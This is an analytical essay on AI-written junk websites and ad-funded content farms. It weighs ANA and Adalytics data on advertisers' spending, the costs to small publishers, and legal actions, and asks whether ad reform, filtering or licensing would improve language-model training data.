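TAG's narrow definition of slop leaves out AI-assisted articles that an editor has improved, and it can't include AI-written sites that show no ads, such as a clinic's blog. The series measures what a few large companies pay junk sites, so it could fall even while the number of AI-written pages on the web grows quickly.

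Even within the sample, advertisers differed greatly, with slop taking 0.11% of one company's spending and 13.84% of another's. Known publishers had effectively no slop. It was most common on obscure sites, where it made up about one impression in 27, and on some smaller exchanges, where the rate reached 4% to 8%.

### What Adalytics found in January 2024

Six months after the ANA's first results, many agencies and exchanges were saying they had dealt with the problem. Adalytics tested this claim on 22 websites that clearly met the trade bodies' definition. Each could show one person more than a thousand ads in a short visit. Adalytics recorded the ads using volunteers' browsers, automated crawlers and archived pages.

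Ads for hundreds of brands owned by ANA members appeared on these sites. Of the 17 brands that the ANA had named as participants in its 2023 study, 16 still had ads there. The US Army, the Federal Trade Commission, and clients of all seven of the largest agency groups did too. Many of the ads carried tracking code from ad-checking companies such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science. The code shows that a company was measuring the ad, but the advertiser may not have paid for blocking.

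This is consistent with the ANA's figures, because Adalytics recorded whether a brand's ads appeared, not what share of its budget they took. A company could cut its MFA spending by 95% and its ads could still appear. Half a percent of the $142 million in the ANA's 2025 sample would buy about 270 million ads at $2.61 per thousand, enough for a few volunteers to see some of them.

Adalytics gives a spending figure for only one company, a Fortune 500 advertiser that it found had spent more than $10 million on MFA sites, although the company's head of media believed its ads hardly ever ran on them. The analysis included ads bought through social networks, directly from sites, and through retailers that use their shopping data to sell ads on other websites. The ANA's series omits most of this spending.

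The Trade Desk did much better than the other buying platforms. It refuses to buy made-for-advertising (MFA) space, and Adalytics saw no ads bought through it on the 22 sites. A platform can therefore keep its customers' ads off these sites by default, if it's willing to give up the fees.

### Who earns money from junk sites

Those fees are the main reason others are slower to act. Selling platforms took 13.2% of web and mobile ad spending in the third quarter of 2025. If a visitor clicks through all 32 slides of the page from Bob's Hideout and loads 288 ads at $2.61 per thousand, the selling platforms earn about 10 cents. A newspaper article with five ads at $3.48 per thousand earns them about a quarter of a cent. Removing the slideshow therefore loses them about 40 times as much per visit as removing the article.

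In 2023, eight of the 25 largest selling platforms in the ANA's study sent more than 15% of the money they handled to MFA sites, and one sent 71%, according to AlikeAudience's *A New Age of Advertising Technology in 2024* (2023). The platform that sent 71% could lose most of its revenue if it enforced the MFA definition strictly.

Google keeps roughly a third of what advertisers spend through Google Ads on AdSense sites, so it earns money from content farms, but those sites also make its search results worse.

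Agencies and marketing departments also benefit from cheap, visible ads. Geoff Litwer of the agency Tinuiti told Adweek, as quoted by Adalytics, that buyers already have the tools to mostly avoid MFA sites. He thinks the sites survive because they help marketers meet superficial targets, especially if a finance chief sets the budget by one measure. Some agencies also buy ad space themselves and resell it to clients without disclosing what they paid, which gives them a reason to prefer cheap space.

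Changing what advertisers aim for might do more than adding another list. The ANA (2026) describes advertisers who switched from seeking the lowest price per ad to seeking the lowest price per ad that met the ANA's quality standards. Their cost per sale or other desired action fell by nearly 40%, even when the ads cost more. The ANA chose these cases, presumably because they were successful, but they show that some advertisers can save money by avoiding junk sites.

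Avoiding MFA sites hasn't removed other kinds of waste. MediaPost's *ANA Finds Programmatic 'Waste' Has Increased 34% In Two Years* compares the ANA's own announcements. MFA sites made up two thirds of the waste in the first report and very little by 2025, yet total estimated waste grew by a third.

### What blocking costs honest publishers

Small publishers lose money when advertisers buy from fewer sites, and the ANA's third-quarter 2025 figures show roughly how much.

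| Sites, ranked by money received | Share of all spending | Share of that money going to MFA sites |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 63.0% | 0% |
| 101 to 500 | 20.3% | 0.77% |
| 501 to 3,000 | 11.0% | 2.50% |
| Below 3,000 | 5.6% | 5.61% |

If every advertiser dropped the sites below rank 3,000, spending on made-for-advertising (MFA) sites would fall by about 42%. But over 94% of the money spent on those lower-ranked sites goes to sites that aren't MFA. For each dollar advertisers kept from an MFA site, they would take nearly $17 from other small sites, which might include local papers and specialist blogs.

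This matters particularly for minority-owned publishers, many of which are small. The 2023 study advised advertisers to use short lists but allowed an exception for those who want to reach these publishers. Exclusion lists seem to do them less harm. Three consultants who reviewed Adalytics' 22 sites found no sign that any had minority owners, though they couldn't identify the owners of some. Jounce's data suggest that Black-owned publishers are less likely than others to get the MFA label.

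Brand-safety software hurts news publishers because it often mistakes serious reporting for dangerous content. According to the ANA, advertisers' keyword lists sometimes block 30% to 50% of the ad space beside professional journalism. Mobian found that older systems had wrongly marked about a third of professional news pages as unsafe, including pages from *Time*, *Newsweek* and Fox News. Mobian sells a competing system, so it has an interest in finding these mistakes.

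Publishers also fear being labeled MFA. Many newspapers show a lot of ads, and some buy visitors. The definition has no fixed threshold, so a newspaper with reporters and editors can't be sure every ad buyer will treat it differently from a slideshow site.

### Courts and regulators

Most recent legal action concerns the power of the companies that run or advise on ad sales, rather than the quality of the pages. In April 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the ad servers that publishers use. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own ad services. If these cases lead to lower fees, publishers will keep more of each advertiser's dollar, which would raise the income of newspapers and content farms by the same proportion.

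American regulators have also made some kinds of blocking riskier. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission allowed two of the largest agency groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on condition that they didn't steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. Individual clients can still choose their own sites. Blocking sites based on how many ads they carry or where their visitors come from probably doesn't conflict with the condition, but an agency might hesitate to apply a list of unreliable news sites to all its clients.

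Trade bodies also have reason to be careful. The World Federation of Advertisers, which helped write the definition of made-for-advertising (MFA) sites, closed its brand-safety group in August 2024, days after X sued it over an alleged advertising boycott.

The European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025 into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers in search results under its rule against hosting other companies' pages on a trusted site. Google sees the rule as protection against spam, but the Commission was concerned that it penalises a common and legitimate way for publishers to make money from their websites.

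## Whether ad reform could improve training data

Suppose advertisers everywhere stopped paying for junk pages. Language models would improve as a result only if five things followed:

1. Content farms lose a large part of their income.
2. Their owners respond by publishing less or taking pages down.
3. The farms' share of newly crawled text falls.
4. The difference survives quality filters and the pooling of new crawls with old ones.
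5. Models trained on the resulting corpus do better.

| Condition | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Farms lose income | Large advertisers have cut spending on made-for-advertising sites since 2023 | Good for arbitrage sites, poor for search farms that use AdSense |
| Owners publish less | Demand Media cut its output after 2011, and YouTube creators uploaded less after losing their ads | Moderate, but these people wrote or filmed by hand |
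| The farms' share of the crawl falls | Counts of ad systems on AI-dominant sites | Weak, because the counts cover sites and models train on pages |
| The change survives filtering | Tests of how filters treat fluent machine-made text | Indirect |
| Models do better | Experiments with junk and synthetic text | Weak for the amounts likely in a real corpus |

### Would owners publish less?

In February 2011, Google's Panda update demoted the pages of Demand Media, a content farm that paid freelancers about $15 an article. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter* reports that the company's visitors fell by about a quarter, from 75.5 million in January to just under 57 million in July. In response, the company halved its spending on cheap how-to articles, deleted thousands of redundant ones and began to require that writers know their subject.

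Mangalindan (2011) reports in *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* that freelancers described a much steeper fall, from tens of thousands of assignments offered a day to about 500. That is the freelancers' own estimate, and it counts offers, so the halved spending is the safer figure.

The company's revenue in the last quarter of 2011 was higher than a year earlier, so it could have afforded to keep publishing the cheap articles. It probably cut them to regain its place in Google's results. An advertiser boycott wouldn't give an owner the same reason to improve.

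The effect of lower ad prices also depends on how much an article costs to write. At the ANA's 2025 prices, a page with ten filled ad slots earns about $25 from 1,000 visits, so a fall of about 41% in ad income would make a $15 article unprofitable. A one-cent article that gets only ten visits earns about 25 cents, and ad income would have to fall by 96% before the article lost money. Lower ad prices would therefore hardly deter somebody who publishes AI-written pages, but closing their ad account might, because it would end their ad income.

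After an advertiser boycott in 2017, YouTube announced that channels would need at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year to earn ad money. From February 2018, channels below either limit could still publish but earned nothing from ads.

*Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) studied 484 German channels with 900 to 1,200 subscribers, comparing those just under the subscriber limit for ads with those just over it, which should otherwise be similar. Over the next six months, the channels that lost their ads uploaded 2.8 fewer videos a month, in a sample that averaged 3.2. The two groups hadn't differed significantly before the change.

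The videos also seem to have got worse, since the share of likes among viewers' ratings was 4.8 percentage points lower. Only channels that made videos on popular subjects cut their uploads by a statistically significant amount. Content farms also choose popular subjects, so this result is mildly encouraging for ad reform.

Lost income can't explain the whole effect, because YouTube said 99% of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues think many creators minded losing their status as YouTube partners. The owner of 18 websites about eggs and similar subjects has no such status to lose, and saves almost no work by stopping. The study also left out the 46% of the original group of channels that had closed by late 2020.

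*Content demonetisation and creators' participation* (Rasskazova, 2026) found a smaller response to YouTube's first restrictions in 2017. The affected creators published 10% less per week, and 3.3% of the sample became inactive between March and October. An AI content farm might react less than either group of creators, because its owner doesn't have to make each page.

### What happened after Google's 2024 penalties

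In March 2024, Google removed many websites from its search results for breaking its spam rules. A search penalty also cuts a site's ad income. Nieman Lab's *Google wants to redirect traffic from AI-generated spam blogs to legit websites* (2024) notes that spam sites often earn that income through Google's own ad tools.

According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's March 2024 Core Update Impact* (2024), Google removed 837 of the 49,345 sites that search specialist Ian Nuttall was tracking, or 1.7%. Those sites had been getting 20.7 million visits a month from search. Nuttall estimated their lost ad revenue at $446,552 a month, an average of about $530 per site. The total works out to about 2.2 cents a visit, close to what the profit formula gives for a page with ten filled ad slots.

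Some sites soon began to reappear in Google's results. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Sites Hit By March 2024 Pure Spam Manual Actions Not Recovering* (2024) reports that none of the 1,000 penalised sites the search consultant Glenn Gabe followed had recovered after two weeks. Another consultant, Marie Haynes, said the penalties had also hit affiliate blogs whose owners had worked for years on fairly decent articles.

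*Can Google Detect and Does it Penalize AI Content*, by Originality.ai, found that Google had penalised 1,446 of 79,000 sites. All the penalised sites it examined had some AI-written posts, and on half of them AI wrote at least 90% of the posts. The company sells AI detection, and without the same figures for sites that Google didn't penalise, the result doesn't show that AI text made a penalty more likely.

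None of these trackers counted what the owners published afterwards, which is what matters for training data. Google's penalty doesn't take a page off the web, so CCBot can still collect it. Brown Brothers Media did stop publishing, at least for a time, but the press exposure may have mattered as much as Google's actions.

Graphite's figures offer weaker evidence. The AI share of new articles levelled off at about half in early 2025, although AI text had not become more expensive. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) links this to an earlier finding that AI articles do far worse than human ones in search. If that is the reason, site owners do respond when visits fall.

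But other search engines may be less strict than Google. In 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions, and for 43.8% of them at least one of the top ten results was on an AI-dominant site. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others.

### How far the AI share could fall

The rates in *DeGenTWeb* suggest that at most about 23% of AI-dominant sites use AdSense, Ezoic or the more selective ad systems. This figure is the sum of the separate rates, so it counts a site twice if it uses two of them.

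Among the sites that first appeared in the study's sample in early 2026, 20.9% were AI-dominant. If ad reform removed 23% of those and nothing else, 4.8 of every 100 new sites would disappear, and the AI-dominant share would fall to 16.9% (16.1 of the remaining 95.2).

| New sites that disappear | AI-dominant share of the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 20.9% |
| AI-dominant sites with one of these ad systems | 16.9% |
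| Every AI-dominant site that ads or affiliate links might pay for | 13.9% |
| All sites with one of these ad systems, whoever wrote them | 20.1% |

The 13.9% uses the upper estimate of 39%, which is generous because it includes sites that live off affiliate commissions.

In the last row, ad reform also reduces the income of human-written sites. The same ad systems appeared on about 19% of the sites that weren't AI-dominant, so cutting off ad money for all sites would shrink the web without noticeably raising the share of human-written text. Only a reform that separates farms from other small publishers would change the mixture.

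Closing ad accounts is more selective, but it also costs some human-written sites their income. He and Govindan found 256 sites that shared an AdSense ID or affiliate tag with another site, and 171 of them were AI-dominant. Closing all the shared accounts would also cut off the other 85.

These figures are shares of sites, and shares of pages could be very different. For example, the 18 AI-written sites that share one AdSense ID have 290,000 posts between them. If they were counted alongside 1,000 AI-written sites for plumbers and clinics with 30 posts each, they would be less than 2% of the sites but have 91% of the posts. If Common Crawl took only 1,000 posts from each of the 18 and every post from the small sites, the 18 would still supply 37.5% of the crawled posts.

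More generally, suppose that the 23% of AI-dominant sites with ads each have *k* times as many crawled pages as the other AI-dominant sites. Then

Ad-funded share of pages on AI-dominant sites = 0.23*k* / (0.23*k* + 0.77)

The share is 23% if *k* is 1, 60% if *k* is 5 and 75% if *k* is 10. *k* is unknown, but somebody could estimate it with little work, because Common Crawl publishes an index of the pages it holds.

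Any fall in AI text's share of the crawl might not last long. Visokay and colleagues found that this share grows by about eight percentage points a year, and at that rate a four-point cut would be reversed in six months. A cut that small would also be hard to distinguish from detector drift.

### Old crawls, filters and the model

If ad reform made the web cleaner, training data would improve slowly, because developers pool many years of crawls. Olmo 3's web data came from 104 crawls. If its developers added the 12 crawls from the first year after a reform, those would make up about a tenth of the total. If the share of AI-generated text fell by four percentage points in the new crawls, it would fall by about 0.4 points in the unfiltered mixture.

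Old websites cost very little to keep running, so pages that farms have already published can also stay online after the ads are gone, and crawlers can collect them again.

Most old crawls contain almost no AI-generated text, so ad reform would matter most for what models learn about recent events and new products.

If ad reform removed pages from the web, the benefit to training data would depend on how developers filter it. The filter for a corpus like FineWeb-Edu would probably reject an article on carpet stains no matter who paid for it, so the corpus's developers would gain nothing if the article had never existed. Developers who use lighter filters would gain more.

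A fall of a few points would probably not change a model's general test scores, since small shares of junk did little harm in the experiments with tweets. Gains are more likely in narrow subjects such as eggs, but nobody has tested this.

### What owners would do instead

An owner who loses ad income can look for other sources of income. ZEW's *Threat of Falling Revenues Drives YouTubers towards Patreon* describes a study of more than 2.8 million posts on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly. Many YouTube creators turned to Patreon when YouTube changed its ad rules in 2017.

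Content farms have few loyal readers, so they can't easily do the same. He and Govindan found newsletter and similar audience-building tools on 2.3% of AI-dominant sites, compared with 7.1% of the others. A farm could more easily add affiliate links, sell links to sites that want a better search ranking, or take money to promote products to chatbots.

Each of these alternatives funds a narrower range of subjects than ads do. An ad can earn money on any page that attracts a visitor, including one on how long to boil an egg, while an affiliate link earns money only if the reader buys something. The amount of content-farm text would therefore probably fall. But the remaining pages would contain more promotion, which stays in the text when developers strip out the ads and could end up in training data.

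Advertisers also gain nothing from better training data, so they are unlikely to pay for reform on those grounds. They have their own reasons to avoid junk, though, and the ANA argues for reform entirely on the basis of advertising results. In late 2025, its better-performing advertisers turned 56.7% of their spending into ads that met its quality standards, compared with 37.5% for the rest. But the share of advertisers who met the standards with more than half of their spending fell from 50.0% to 43.8% in one quarter.

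Advertisers' interests also differ from those of people who train models. A company that sells egg cookers might profit from ads beside a thousand AI-written posts about eggs. If real people read the posts and some of them buy a cooker, the company has no reason to pull its ads, even if half the cooking times are wrong.

### Who pays for the alternatives

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Who gains | Main weakness |
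|---|---|---|---|
| Ad reform | Ad platforms and some small publishers | Advertisers and well-known publishers | Misses sites without ads |
| Search penalties | Penalised sites, including some honest ones | People who search, and competing publishers | Leaves the pages on the web |
| Better filtering | The developer | The same developer | Keeps fluent mistakes |
| Older archives | The developer | The same developer | Contain nothing recent |
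| Labels for AI text | Publishers or makers of AI models | Developers and readers | Farms have no reason to comply |
| Licensing and pay-per-crawl | The developer | Publishers and the developer | Mostly reaches large publishers |

Filtering has the simplest incentives, because the developer who pays for it gets the better model. It also works on old crawls and needs no one else's agreement. Discarding text seems less harmful than it once did. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* cites research showing that models can train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised its estimate of the usable supply by two to five times. Repetition helps only up to a point, because large models soon learn what they can from a small corpus.

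Developers who rely on older archives avoid most AI text and pay almost nothing extra, but their models know less about the present. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that today's models are good because people wrote so much without them, and asked what later models will learn from if people stop doing so.

Labels on AI text would help developers weight or remove it without the mistakes that detectors make. Careful people already take some precautions. For example, He and Govindan kept the AI-written websites they made for their tests off the public web, partly to keep the text out of training data. But a content farm that credits its articles to an invented author is unlikely to label them honestly.

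Licensing means a developer pays a publisher for the right to use its text. Under pay-per-crawl, a site charges a crawler for each page it fetches. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a related scheme for AI agents that read pages on a user's behalf. Each publisher would set a price per million tokens, and agents could read a limited amount for free. The proposal covers reading by agents, not training, but its arithmetic is useful for both.

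At $5 per million tokens, a 1,000-token story about a council meeting would earn half a cent each time an agent read it, and half a cent in total from a developer who copied it once for training. To recover a tenth of the story's $300 cost from one developer, the newspaper would have to charge $30,000 per million tokens. A content farm that spent one cent on an article of the same length would recover its cost after two reads at $5, so a flat price per token would reward cheap text much as the ad auction does.

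Licensing has an advantage because the buyer cares what the page contains. A developer can test whether a newspaper's archive improves a model and refuse to pay for a content farm's. It can also afford a lot of text at modest prices, since all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would cost $75 million at $5 per million tokens.

Ad reform could also fund new writing if advertisers moved their money from junk sites to publishers that employ reporters. By the ANA's figures, if made-for-advertising sites still receive 1.1% of a $123 billion market and sellers keep 73.2% of that money, the sites earn about $990 million a year. That would pay for 3.3 million local news stories at $300 each.

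Those stories would total about 3.3 billion tokens, or 1/4,500 of FineWeb, but many would contain facts that nobody else had written down. This estimate is the best case, because advertisers might well spend the money on television or social media instead. Many of the stories would also never reach an open corpus, since most reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler.
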